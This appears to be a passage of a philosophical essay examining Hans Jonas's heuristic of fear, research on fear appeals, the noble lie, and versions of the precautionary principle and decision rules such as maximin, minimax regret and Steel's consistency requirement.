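People can follow the bad forecast only if somebody has made one, and they probably won't follow it unless they care about what it describes. Jonas thought both conditions usually fail for the distant effects of technology, because nobody has lived through the harms yet and the people who will suffer them have not been born. He therefore began his ethics of the future with two preliminary duties: to picture these effects, and to summon up a feeling appropriate to them.

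### The two duties

Jonas wanted a new science of long-range prediction, a "comparative futurology", to help us picture the future (quoted in Dinneen, 2014, *Hans Jonas’s Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’*). A projection is only the start, though. If geologists calculate that an aquifer will run dry in 150 years, someone who takes the duty seriously also imagines the town above it when the taps stop, and who would still be living there.

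The feeling is harder to produce. Thomas Hobbes built his political theory on the fear of violent death, which people feel without effort, and Jonas thought this ordinary fear would mostly be enough to prevent nuclear war. He worried more about the slow exhaustion and pollution of the planet, which everyone in an industrial society contributes to and few people fear from day to day. People have to cultivate fear for unborn strangers until a distant evil affects them as if it threatened their own family. Jonas called the result a "spiritual sort of fear".

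Jonas wanted feeling as well as argument because a person can accept a flawless proof that he has a duty and still not act. Ferguson quotes him as saying that "the arc of sentiment" must bridge the gap between the proof and the motive.

### Fear as a means of discovery

Psychologists often use "heuristic" for a mental shortcut, such as choosing a restaurant by the length of its queue. Ferguson allows that Jonas may partly have meant this, since revulsion is quicker than knowledge. But he thinks the more important sense comes from the Greek *heuriskein*, to discover. Jonas's heuristic of fear means imagining a possible loss, and letting oneself fear it, to discover what must be protected.

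Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* is one of Jonas's examples. The people in the novel are healthy, safe and content, thanks to drugs and conditioning from birth. Many readers recoil anyway, and when they ask themselves why, they find that they value something besides contentment. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) applies the method to weapons that choose their own targets.

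Dinneen distinguishes this from the older practice of casuistry, in which lawyers and moralists test a known principle on difficult cases. Jonas invents the case first to find a principle that nobody has yet stated, so the case only needs to be possible. Huxley's society may never exist, but a reader can learn from it that contentment is not enough.

Jonas's heuristic of fear differs from a forecast because it does not require an estimate of how likely an outcome is. A reader may learn from Huxley to value freedom, but he still needs evidence about a particular antidepressant to know whether it threatens that freedom. The heuristic is a reason to give dangers more attention at the beginning of an inquiry, when people may not know what they stand to lose. Jonas needs his other arguments, not the heuristic, to justify giving harms extra weight or accepting weaker proof of them.

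#### Are evils easier to recognise than goods?

Jonas starts with fear rather than hope because he thinks people perceive evils more directly than goods and disagree about them less. This is plausible for many evils. Ten people describing an ideal city would argue about cars, churches and taxes, but they would all agree that it should not have cholera in the water.

The heuristic is much less plausible for technologies that might change human beings, where Jonas most needs it. Many people recoiled from in vitro fertilisation when the first child conceived that way was born in 1978, and far fewer do now. Revulsion at something harmful can feel the same as revulsion at something merely unfamiliar. People who disagree about what a good human life is will also recoil from different things. Jonas had come close to admitting this in an earlier book. In a passage quoted in *The Heuristics of Fear*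 (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015), he writes that diagnosing an emergency implies some idea of what would not be one, just as sickness implies an idea of health.

Fear also works best as a guide to losing things people already have. In 1900 parents feared losing their children to infections, but they could not fear losing antibiotics, which did not exist yet. To see what they were missing, they would have had to imagine a cure, which is closer to hope than to fear. Someone who relies on fear alone will therefore tend to overlook benefits that have not arrived yet.

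#### The first word

Jonas himself puts limits on the method. In passages that Ferguson quotes, Jonas says that what people fear most is not necessarily what most deserves fear, and that the heuristic is "an extremely useful first word" in the search for goodness but surely not the last. Franzini Tibaldeo adds that the imperative of responsibility rests on Jonas's theory of value in nature, not on fear. On that view, people have duties to protect future generations even if they feel no fear for them, and being terrified does not prove anything.

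Panic does not help with this kind of discovery. Ferguson gives the example of a scuba diver whose panic makes her desperate to reach the surface and less able to get there safely. The fear Jonas recommends is one that people bring about deliberately so they can stop to examine it. It also has a definite object, because a person with a vague feeling that technology is going wrong cannot learn from it what he values until he can say what he is afraid of losing.

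A fear can have a definite object and still be unreasonable. Coronel Tarancón (2023), in *La sabiduría del temor*, points out that people can form images with no connection to reality. He separates rational fear, which relies on scientific knowledge and leads to prevention, from paranoid fear, which encourages authoritarian politics. The distinction is sound but hard to apply to the dangers Jonas had in mind. Dinneen notes that in 1979 Jonas regarded all quantitative predictions about the environment as uncertain, so people had no settled science to check their fears against.

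### Can there be a duty to be afraid?

Ferguson separates several meanings of the odd-sounding claim that somebody ought to be afraid. It could mean that fear is fitting because the danger is real, that fear is useful, or that fear shows good character, just as delight at other people's misfortunes shows bad character.

Ferguson finds all three claims in Jonas, and he thinks Jonas also makes a stronger one, that people have a duty to make themselves afraid. But nobody can feel an emotion on command, and philosophers generally accept that people have no duty to do what they cannot do.

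Ferguson's solution comes from Aristotle, who described fear as a pain or disturbance that comes from imagining a future evil. Aristotle thought that people can partly control their imagination, though not always, as dreams show. A driver approaching a junction where she once nearly crashed can choose to remember that day and picture how it might have ended. Whether or not her heart races, she has done what she can, and she will probably drive more carefully. On Ferguson's reading, Jonas demands this kind of deliberate imagining on behalf of future people.

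Aristotle also held that fear makes people deliberate, and he advised lawgivers to make faraway dangers seem close so that citizens would stay alert, like sentries at night. Jonas goes further in asking all citizens to do this to themselves.

Ferguson's reading makes the duty coherent, but it also shows how the exercise can mislead. A danger can be far off in time or improbable, and a vivid imagination makes both kinds feel close. Suppose a waste dump is certain to kill 100 people in 200 years. Their deaths will be as bad as deaths next week, so picturing them as neighbours corrects a mistake. Now suppose another dump has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 100 people next week. Someone who pictures these victims just as vividly may come to feel that they are about to die, although the expected number of deaths is only 0.0001. People who summon up fear should therefore use it to judge how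 bad an outcome would be, and estimate its probability by other means.

Ferguson adds that a demand to share a fear is often a demand to join a group. When members of a movement tell a friend that she should be afraid too, they give her some reason to reexamine her feelings. But a whole movement can be mistaken, so she may reasonably conclude that she was right to be calm.

#### Ferguson's objections

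Ferguson thinks the demand makes sense but has four objections to Jonas's argument for it. One is that Jonas may overestimate how much people need emotion to act well. An accountant can set aside money for storing nuclear waste over the next thousand years without feeling dread. Jonas could reply that indifference to the future is so entrenched that only a powerful feeling will overcome it. As Ferguson says, this is a psychological claim, and Jonas makes it without empirical evidence.

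Another objection is that Jonas never says who should be afraid, or how much. Taken literally, his demand applies equally to children, people with no power to change anything, and people who find this kind of emotional exercise unusually hard. Probably the best reply, which Ferguson does not consider, draws on Coronel Tarancón's observation that Jonas reverses Kant's "you can, because you must" into "you must, because you can". If duties grow with power, a minister or a chief engineer has a much stronger duty to imagine disasters than a ten-year-old. But then Jonas's argument gives little support to campaigns that try to frighten everybody.

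Ferguson also warns that fear can turn into despair, exhaustion, resentment or stubborn denial. Jonas could answer that fear is only a starting point and that people should move past it once it has served its purpose, but he gives little guidance on how. Franzini Tibaldeo finds part of an answer in Jonas's "courage of responsibility", the resolve to look after something fragile instead of freezing or running away. He thinks fear does good when people discuss it in public, and that otherwise they may withdraw into private interests.

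Ferguson's remaining objection is that the heuristic may lead to authoritarian politics. Two of Jonas's replies depend on how fear affects people's behaviour, so I consider that first.

### Do frightening messages work?

Psychologists use the term "fear appeal" for a message that tries to persuade people by describing a danger. The largest body of evidence on fear appeals comes from public health, where campaigners have used them against smoking, unsafe sex and many other things.

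In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Wilson, Albarracín and colleagues (2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. They included a study only if it varied how much fear a message depicted, had a valid comparison group, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Across these outcomes combined, the average effect was a little under 0.3 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the more frightening material scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

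Fear appeals work on average, but not dramatically. Albarracín said in Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) that the studies compared groups that had seen more or less frightening content, not necessarily frightened people with unfrightened ones. She advised against relying on fear alone and thought that teaching people the skills to change would usually work better.

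The effect of fear seems to depend a good deal on whether people have a remedy they can use. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when the message also convinced people that they could act effectively against the danger. Strong appeals that failed to do this produced the most defensiveness. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung and has no idea how to quit may just look away. *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, which summarises six meta-analyses, goes further and concludes that information about coping matters more than information about the threat. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) accepts that fear appeals have a moderately positive effect on average, but says that researchers do not fully understand the role of information about remedies.

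*Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, but it offers little evidence about behaviour. Only one of the studies measured what people did, and there a frightening flipchart about tetanus led to no more vaccinations than the same flipchart without the frightening part. Fear can also backfire. According to *Misinformation lingers in memory* (2017), when Nyhan and colleagues showed people images of sick children to convince them of the dangers of not vaccinating, the images strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

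Specialists and the organisations that run campaigns have argued for decades about whether fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (2021) notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

The positive average effect of fear appeals may overstate the support for Jonas. Health campaigners usually ask people to protect themselves, often by doing one simple thing, and *Misinformation lingers in memory* reports that fear appeals work better for one-off actions than for repeated ones. Jonas asks people to protect those not yet born, and Ferguson quotes him as demanding "a revocation of the whole life-style" of industrial societies, which no individual can achieve with a single action. If feasible remedies matter as much as these reviews suggest, fear on Jonas's scale is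 more likely to produce defensiveness, unless somebody breaks the task into steps that people can take.

These studies also measure persuasion, whereas Jonas was interested in discovery as well. A campaign can persuade people without helping them understand their own values better. Ferguson cites research by Meijnders, Midden and Wilke on messages about carbon dioxide, which suggests that fear can make people think more critically, but this is little support for such an important part of Jonas's theory.

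### Benign tyranny and the noble lie

Jonas doubted that elected governments would protect future people. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, he therefore considers whether Marxist states might inspire frugality better than liberal, capitalist ones, and whether an ecological emergency might call for a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights". He also discusses Plato's noble lie, a falsehood that rulers tell for the good of the city. According to Dinneen, Jonas thought such a lie might have to suffice if people could not bear the truth, and he toyed with a politics of fear disguised as hope.

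These remarks alarmed many readers. Ferguson quotes the historian Richard Wolin, who says that Jonas "flirts with the model of educational dictatorship" and does not trust ordinary citizens to want what is good. Wolin insists on compelling evidence of an approaching catastrophe before anyone even considers emergency measures, and then only as a last resort. He is right to put the burden of proof on those who propose such measures. A dictatorship is also hard to reverse, so granting emergency powers because of a merely credible forecast is the kind of gamble Jonas tells people to avoid.

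Tyranny also fits badly with the capacity for responsibility that Jonas wanted to protect, since people who only obey orders get little chance to use it. Dinneen cites Marianna Gensabella Furnari, who similarly argues that the noble lie is self-contradictory because it uses coercion to impose a responsibility that should come from freedom.

Dinneen defends Jonas by reading the passages on tyranny as further exercises in the heuristic of fear. He argues that Jonas describes the dictatorship a worsening crisis might make necessary so that readers will frighten themselves into restraint while they still have a choice. The book offers support for this reading. Jonas wants people to change "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", and he wonders whether the noble lie underestimates them, because the grim truth might inspire them too. Franzini Tibaldeo agrees that the remarks are a provocation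 and thinks Jonas mentions ecological tyranny only as something to avoid at all costs.

Dinneen's reading is probably half right. Jonas clearly preferred voluntary restraint, but in his memoirs, which Ferguson quotes, he looks back on the controversy and says that "certain limitations on freedom" will be essential for survival. He adds that anyone who openly doubts whether democracy and individualism suit the challenges ahead will be suspected of supporting dictatorship, and that Karl Popper had accused him of this. Here Jonas was no longer inventing a scenario to shock people. Dinneen's reading also assumes that tyranny would be the practical answer in a severe enough crisis. The Soviet government had ample power, yet its irrigation schemes dried up most of the Aral Sea. Dinneen asks whether a well-intentioned and well-informed tyranny has ever existed but offers no example.

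The noble lie would also ruin the heuristic. Readers can learn from *Brave New World* because they know it is a novel. If a government passes off an invented catastrophe as a forecast, citizens cannot judge how much to sacrifice. Once they find out, they will be slower to believe the next warning, which may be true.

Coronel Tarancón describes a dilemma in which voters will not tolerate the measures that ecology requires. He argues that if people accept a scientifically realistic picture of the catastrophe, they can see preventive restrictions as the lesser evil and put up with them. This is better than deceiving them, but it depends on the picture being accurate, because people who believe an exaggerated one will put up with restrictions they do not need.

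### Hope and care

Jonas's German title, *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* ("the principle of responsibility"), answers *Das Prinzip Hoffnung* ("the principle of hope"), which the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch published in the 1950s. Bloch thought that the world and human beings are unfinished. He argued that people should understand themselves through what they have not yet become, and that hope directs them towards it.

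Jonas thought this was dangerous because someone who regards present humanity as a preliminary stage may be willing to risk it for the finished version. He feared that such hopes might combine with the ambition to master nature through technology. He thought human beings were already complete enough to be worth preserving, and would always be capable of both good and evil. Franzini Tibaldeo reports that Jonas later admitted he had been too harsh on Bloch. Jonas had been afraid that political movements might use Bloch's philosophy.

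Coronel Tarancón defends Jonas's preference for fear by arguing that fear can teach people something that hope cannot. He argues that people who hope extend their present idea of themselves into the future, whereas people who imagine losing their humanity see it in a new way. This underrates hope. People who hoped for a world without slavery imagined one different from the world they knew, and they helped others see as evil what most had accepted as normal.

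Hope is not clearly a better motive than fear either. Coronel Tarancón notes that many political campaigners choose hopeful messages about the climate because they believe apocalyptic ones paralyse people. But he also cites Hornsey and Fielding, who in 2016 found no evidence that messages about progress in cutting emissions were an effective strategy. The contrast between hope and fear may also be overdrawn, since a fear appeal with a feasible remedy already contains some hope, and Jonas himself called hope a condition for action.

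Care may be a better guide. The parent in Jonas's example of the newborn is afraid when the baby has a fever because she already cares about it. She also wants the child to learn and flourish, so she would mind if it missed out on a good school. A person who cared about future generations in this way would have reason to consider how technology could benefit them as well as how it could harm them. It is hard to care about people who do not exist yet, just as it is hard to fear for them, so the duty to picture their lives would remain, but fear would no longer be the only fitting response.

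Jonas wrote that hope and daring should lead at some times, but he thought that his own time called for fear. He ends the book by admitting that he is one-sided and appealing to Aristotle's advice to lean away from the fault one is more likely to commit. That advice favours fear only while people are too complacent, and it favours hope where they already fear a technology more than the evidence warrants.

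## Precautionary principles and the objection that they forbid everything

Jonas addressed his imperative to public policy, but he never turned it into a rule that an official could apply to a pesticide or a power station. Governments were already writing such rules. West Germany based its environmental policy in the mid-1970s on the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, literally a principle of care beforehand, and the UN General Assembly adopted an early international version in its 1982 World Charter for Nature. When the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued against the idea in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), at least fourteen international documents contained some version of it. These versions differ so much that a person can sensibly accept one and reject another.

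### A damage condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that all versions of the precautionary principle have the same three parts. According to the summary in Turner and Hartzell's *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004), a damage condition specifies the harm, a knowledge condition specifies how much people must know about the link between an activity and that harm, and a remedy specifies what to do when both conditions hold. For example, if a food additive might cause cancer, and at least one animal study suggests that it does, its maker must put a warning on the packet. Replacing the warning with a ban, or requiring ten studies instead of one, would produce a different precautionary principle.

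The best-known version is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Its damage condition is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, and its knowledge condition is a lack of full scientific certainty. Its remedy forbids governments from using that lack of certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures, but does not require them to take any. Turner and Hartzell point out that someone who takes no precautions complies with the principle, as long as he does not give scientific uncertainty as his excuse.

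Sunstein regards weak versions like this one as truisms, though useful ones. He cites a 1998 survey in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until they were sure it was a problem. Regulators have reasoned the same way, and waited for proof about asbestos until it was too late to prevent a great deal of lung disease.

The Wingspread statement of 1998 is much stronger. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met to write it. Its damage condition covers any threat of harm to human health or the environment, serious or not. Its knowledge condition is that some causes and effects are "not fully established scientifically". When both conditions are met, people should take precautionary measures, and whoever proposes the activity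 bears the burden of proof.

The statement leaves open what counts as a precautionary measure. Turner and Hartzell distinguish abstaining from an activity, making the harm less likely, reducing the harm, and repairing it afterwards. For a chemical plant these might mean not building it, using thicker tanks, building it away from the town, and setting up a fund to clean up spills. A company that built the plant in the middle of town and paid into the fund could claim to have followed the statement.

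The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) tried to make the principle usable and to stop governments from using it to disguise protectionism. Its damage condition is that the possible effects would breach the level of protection the European Union has chosen. Its knowledge condition is that a preliminary scientific evaluation gives "reasonable grounds for concern", but there is too little data to assess the risk fully. The remedy can be anything from a research project to a ban, and sometimes the right response is to do nothing.

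The Commission also requires any measure to be proportional. It says a total ban may be out of proportion to a possible risk, though in some cases a ban is the only adequate response. Officials must compare the benefits and drawbacks of acting with those of not acting, and revise the measure as the science improves. They may put the burden of proof on a producer in a particular case, but not as a general rule.

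Proportionality here means fitting a measure to the chosen level of protection, and the Commission says that choosing this level is a political decision. A government that wants almost no risk from food additives can therefore call a very harsh measure proportional. Comparing costs and benefits limits this, but the Commission adds that health takes precedence over economic considerations. Sunstein objects that a very slight improvement in health would not justify an enormous expense, and that large expenses can themselves damage health.

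### Did Jonas found the precautionary principle?

Jonas's priority of the bad forecast fits the same form, but with very different contents.

| | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas, 1979 | The end of humanity or of genuine human life | A credible forecast | Refuse the gamble, whatever the benefit |
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not use the uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures |
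| Wingspread, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | Some causes and effects not fully established | Take precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
| European Commission, 2000 | Effects that breach the chosen level of protection | Reasonable grounds for concern after a preliminary scientific evaluation | Anything from research to a ban, in proportion |

Jonas sets by far the narrowest damage condition and the most severe remedy. An official who followed only Jonas would have no guidance on a pesticide that killed fish in one river.

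Writers on Jonas sometimes credit him with formulating the precautionary principle. In *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, Bertrand Guillaume (2019) finds two large differences between Jonas's ethics and the principle. Precautionary laws are provisional, since legislators expect to adjust them as scientists learn more, whereas Jonas thought the uncertainty about technology's distant effects would never go away. Jonas also wanted an absolute moral obligation towards the future, while the legal principle is for managing particular risks and takes account of economic costs. Guillaume adds that Jonas never used the word *Vorsorgeprinzip*, the German term for the precautionary principle.

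The dates also count against the claim, since West Germany had its principle several years before *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* came out in 1979. Jonas had lectured on technology and responsibility in 1972, but a similar, earlier idea is not evidence of influence. It is fairer to say that he gave one of the deepest arguments for precaution and meant it for dangers much larger than those most precautionary laws deal with.

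The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also suggests that Jonas may be the source of a rule that people should give more weight to findings of danger than to findings of safety. Critics say this rule would distort people's beliefs over time. They are right, but Jonas's own rule is about how to act, not what to believe.

### The paralysis objection

Sunstein's target is a strong precautionary principle, closer to Wingspread than to Rio. It requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive. People usually complain that such a principle would cost too much. Sunstein's complaint is that it "leads in no direction at all". His argument has two premises:

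1. A strong precautionary principle forbids any option that carries a possible risk to health, safety or the environment.
2. Every option carries such a risk, including strict regulation and doing nothing.

It follows that the principle forbids every option.

Nuclear power is one of Sunstein's examples. A reactor accident could kill people, and nobody can show that the chance of one is zero, so the principle forbids reactors. A country without reactors may burn more coal, which causes fatal heart and lung disease and warms the climate, so the principle forbids that as well. Sunstein mentions that China turned to nuclear power partly to reduce its air pollution and greenhouse gases. He thought solar and wind power had problems of feasibility and expense, but that point is weaker now than it was in 2003 because both have become much cheaper. Still, a country that gave up reactors and coal before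 it had enough power from other sources would have hospitals without electricity, which the principle also forbids.

Even the response to an accident can be dangerous. After the Chernobyl disaster, the Soviet authorities moved about 400,000 people away from the fallout. Sunstein doubts that this was justified on health grounds, because the authorities should have weighed the radiation people avoided against the anxiety, depression and suicides that relocation can cause.

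One could try to answer the objection by rejecting the first premise. The Wingspread statement applies when "an activity" raises threats, and a ban on reactors is arguably not an activity. But if a ban leads to a new coal plant, the fact that the government merely refused something does not make the people who breathe the smoke any safer. The statement also calls for decision-makers to examine the full range of alternatives, "including no action", which makes little sense if inaction is automatically safe.

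The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Sunstein attacks a straw man. It says he assumes that any risk triggers the principle, although most versions mention serious dangers. It also says he assumes that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal, although the history of regulation suggests otherwise. The first complaint is only partly fair. The Rio declaration is limited to serious or irreversible damage, but the Wingspread statement is not. Sunstein also quotes campaigners who wanted to stop an activity if there was even a small doubt about its safety and the worst case was bad enough.

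Limiting the principle to serious dangers is not enough to rescue it. In 2003 Martin Peterson, a philosopher who later turned against precautionary principles, proposed that decision-makers should rule out any option with any chance of an outcome worse than some very bad threshold. If the threshold is a disaster that kills 10,000 people, a country choosing between reactors, coal and blackouts will probably have to rule out all three.

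The objection that the strong principle forbids everything does not depend on all risks being equal. Even if coal were a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear power, the strong principle would forbid both, because both carry a possible risk. Choosing nuclear power as the less dangerous option requires comparing the two, and the strong principle provides no method for doing that. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful in practice only because they notice some dangers and overlook others, partly through habits such as neglecting probabilities. For example, a campaigner against nuclear reactors might picture an accident but overlook the smoke from burning coal.

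The objection therefore works against a principle that forbids every option with a possible risk, but not against the Commission's version, which requires officials to consider the harms of inaction as well. Any defensible precautionary principle has to include a similar requirement and also limit which dangers count.

### Credible and merely conceivable dangers

Manson calls a version with the weakest possible knowledge condition the "catastrophe principle". It requires people to take precautions if it is merely possible that an activity will lead to a catastrophe. He compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because disbelief might bring eternal punishment. Critics of Pascal reply that, for all anyone knows, God might punish people who believe in order to avoid punishment and reward those who follow the evidence.

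If a catastrophe only has to be conceivable to justify a precaution, anyone can oppose that precaution by inventing a catastrophe it might cause. A virus laboratory could conceivably release a germ that kills everyone, so this standard requires closing it. The standard also requires keeping it open, because the laboratory could conceivably find the only vaccine against some future plague.

Turner and Hartzell warn that demanding more evidence creates a threshold problem. A precautionary principle is supposed to help people who lack proof, so it becomes useless in the cases it was designed for if they need strong evidence of danger before applying it. The principle has to require more than a plausible story of harm but less than a finished risk assessment, and the texts are vague about how much evidence is enough. Gardiner asks for "realistic" outcomes and the Commission for reasonable grounds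 for concern.

David Resnik considers a threat plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, which people can judge by such things as whether the hypothesis is coherent, whether it explains much, and whether something similar has happened before. In 1974, for example, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that the gases in refrigerators and spray cans would drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone caused by these gases, but the chemists had described each step from the spray can to the damage, and other scientists could test the steps separately.

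The 1974 warning about spray cans and the ozone layer is a good model for separating a credible danger from a conceivable one. First, somebody should be able to explain how the activity would cause the harm without contradicting what scientists already know. Second, there should be better evidence for this danger than for the opposite one. In 1974 there was no comparable case that spray cans were protecting the ozone layer, so the warning was not cancelled out, whereas the stories about the virus laboratory cancelled each other out.

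These tests can miss real dangers. When manufacturers introduced the same gases around 1930, nobody could have explained how they would harm the ozone layer, so the danger would have failed the first test. Jonas worried about this kind of ignorance. But a rule that blocked the gases because of dangers nobody had thought of would have blocked every other new chemical too, including any safer ones. Many refrigerators at the time used poisonous gases that killed people when they leaked. Monitoring a new technology after its introduction is more sensible, so that people find such dangers earlier.

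Resnik says that people may accept a threat as plausible while thinking it almost certain not to happen. If so, plausibility is enough to justify looking into a danger, but it can't by itself justify a drastic remedy. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence leads to more research, somewhat stronger evidence to public disclosure, and still stronger evidence to controls. Alan Randall's version of the precautionary principle similarly ties the strength of the remedy to the strength of the evidence and the seriousness of the threat. A sufficiently terrible threat could therefore justify strong measures on weaker evidence, but some evidence would still be needed.

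A precautionary principle should apply the same threshold of evidence to the dangers of using a technology and the dangers of refusing it, as with Jonas's exception for rescues. If a plausible mechanism is enough to count a reactor accident as a danger, it is enough to count deaths from coal smoke, for which the evidence is much better.

### Gardiner's limits on maximin

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids paralysis by using maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Any list of options includes at least one that meets this standard, so maximin cannot forbid them all.

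Maximin is too cautious as a general rule, though. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one option that leads to 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and another that leads to 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because 6 is better than 5. Most people would give up one point of safety for the chance to gain eight. Gardiner, writing in 2006, therefore took over some restrictions from the political philosopher John Rawls and allows maximin only if

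- people have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes,
- they care little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees,
- the options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes, and
- the outcomes they are considering are realistic.

This is a much better principle than the one Sunstein attacks. Suppose a town can get its drinking water from a safe reservoir or from a slightly cheaper one near an old mine, and geologists have found a realistic way for poison to leak into the second but cannot say how likely it is. The saving is trivial and the worst outcome is mass poisoning, so the town should use the safe reservoir even without knowing the probability of a leak.

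Gardiner thinks his principle matches people's judgments in the central cases of precaution, including climate change. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes this and argues that various precautionary practices in navigation match those judgments better. The first restriction also looks doubtful. Sunstein describes a choice between losing $20 for certain and taking a 1% chance of losing $1,980. The gamble's expected loss is slightly smaller, at $19.80, but he says most people would rather lose the $20. They are taking a precaution even though they know the exact probability.

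*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) separates two motives that explain the difference. People may dislike not knowing the probabilities, or they may think worse outcomes deserve extra attention even when they know the probabilities. The paper argues that the second motive is the better basis for a precautionary principle. That motive can also support a milder rule that gives bad outcomes extra weight without looking only at the worst one.

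#### When the benefits are enormous

Gardiner's restriction on gains causes the most trouble for technologies that promise a great deal. Suppose biologists engineer a soil microbe that would make fertiliser for crops and so end world hunger. They also find that the microbe could realistically spread out of control and ruin harvests everywhere, but nobody can say how likely this is. The outcome is unacceptable and there are no reliable probabilities, but Gardiner's principle doesn't apply because people care a great deal about ending hunger. The principle neither forbids the microbe nor permits it, so people have to decide in some other way.

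The answer also depends on who is deciding. The extra food might matter little to a country with full supermarkets but would matter a great deal to one with regular famines. For the second country, the outcome without the microbe may itself be unacceptable, so there is no safe minimum to guarantee.

Jonathan Aldred offers a way to save the restriction by interpreting it to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them, even one that people value highly. This makes Gardiner's principle apply to more cases, but it relies on the same kind of judgment as Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity. The interpretation is plausible if the worst outcome is human extinction, but less so if the microbe would cause a famine, because the benefit is also preventing starvation, and one can compare the deaths caused with the deaths prevented.

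Some writers prefer a rule called minimax regret, which does count lost benefits. An outcome's regret is how much worse it is than the best achievable outcome in the same circumstances, and the rule selects the option with the smallest maximum regret. In an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying, and people can treat it with an iron compound or leave it alone. The lake's death counts as −12 and the harm the compound does to animals as −5. Scientists disagree about whether the lake will recover only if it is treated, recover either way, or die either way.

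| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Leave alone | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Under maximin, the lake should be left alone, because the worst outcome is then −12, compared with −17 if it is treated. Under minimax regret, it should be treated, because the maximum regret is then 5, if the treatment is wasted, compared with 7 if the lake is left alone and treatment would have saved it. Hansson thinks maximin is the truly precautionary rule. But both choices are precautions in the ordinary sense, so "better safe than sorry" does not decide between them.

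Minimax regret, applied to the microbe, compares the gain people would miss by refusing it with the loss they would suffer if it went wrong. It favours release only if the gain is larger. The rule accounts for enormous benefits, but like maximin it gives the same answer whether the chance of disaster is one in three or one in a million.

### Steel's consistency requirement

Daniel Steel, another philosopher, starts from the idea behind the Rio declaration that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction against a serious threat. He treats this as a rule about methods, under which people who lack numerical probabilities should not rely on a way of making decisions that requires them, such as standard cost-benefit analysis. Because this rule excludes some common practices, it is one reply to the charge that the weak versions of the principle are empty.

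To get a recommendation from the principle, one still has to specify a harm, a level of knowledge and a precaution. Steel's proportionality requirement has two parts. Consistency requires that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires that people choose the least costly of the precautions that pass this test.

The choice between nuclear reactors and coal shows how the first requirement prevents paralysis. Suppose the harm is 1,000 deaths, the required knowledge is a plausible mechanism, and the precaution is a ban on reactors. If the country would burn coal instead, there is a plausible mechanism by which the ban would cause 1,000 deaths, so the principle also recommends against the ban. That version is inconsistent, so the first requirement rules it out. One could instead try a precaution that is unlikely to kill 1,000 people,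 such as stronger buildings around the reactors.

One could also demand better evidence, which might restore consistency but probably not the case against reactors. Deaths from coal smoke are better documented than the chance of such a deadly accident, so a stricter knowledge condition would tend to exclude the accident first and leave a case against coal. Steel advises choosing a safety target and then using the least strict knowledge condition that still gives consistent results. This rule allows action on weak evidence when the precaution is harmless, but requires stronger evidence when the precaution is itself dangerous.

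Steel's principle works well for the microbe if refusing it means that millions of people continue to starve. A permanent ban would then fail the consistency test, because it would cause the kind of harm the principle is meant to prevent. Trials in a sealed greenhouse might pass. But many enormous benefits don't prevent any serious harm. A technology might make people who are already healthy and comfortable far richer. Banning it would not harm them in the relevant sense, so the ban could pass the test.

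Efficiency only partly corrects this. If a less burdensome precaution also meets the safety target, Steel prefers it to a ban that would forfeit the benefits. If only a ban meets the target, the ban stands, however much people lose from it. People could avoid this by choosing a less ambitious target, but they would then have to weigh the benefits against the danger when setting it, and consistency and efficiency do not specify how.

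### Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle

Sunstein never claimed that precautions were pointless, and he later proposed his own Anti-Catastrophe Principle in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005). For catastrophic risks to which people cannot assign probabilities, he recommends identifying the worst-case scenarios and choosing the approach that eliminates the worst of them. He thinks this may be one reason for aggressive action against global warming. He treats irreversible harms separately.

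This principle avoids his own objection because it compares options instead of forbidding each one that carries a risk. If coal could lead to a climate catastrophe worse than any reactor accident, and nobody can give probabilities for either, the principle favours reactors. Applying it honestly means also listing the worst cases of refusing a technology, which Sunstein asked for in 2003 when he told regulators to take a wider view.

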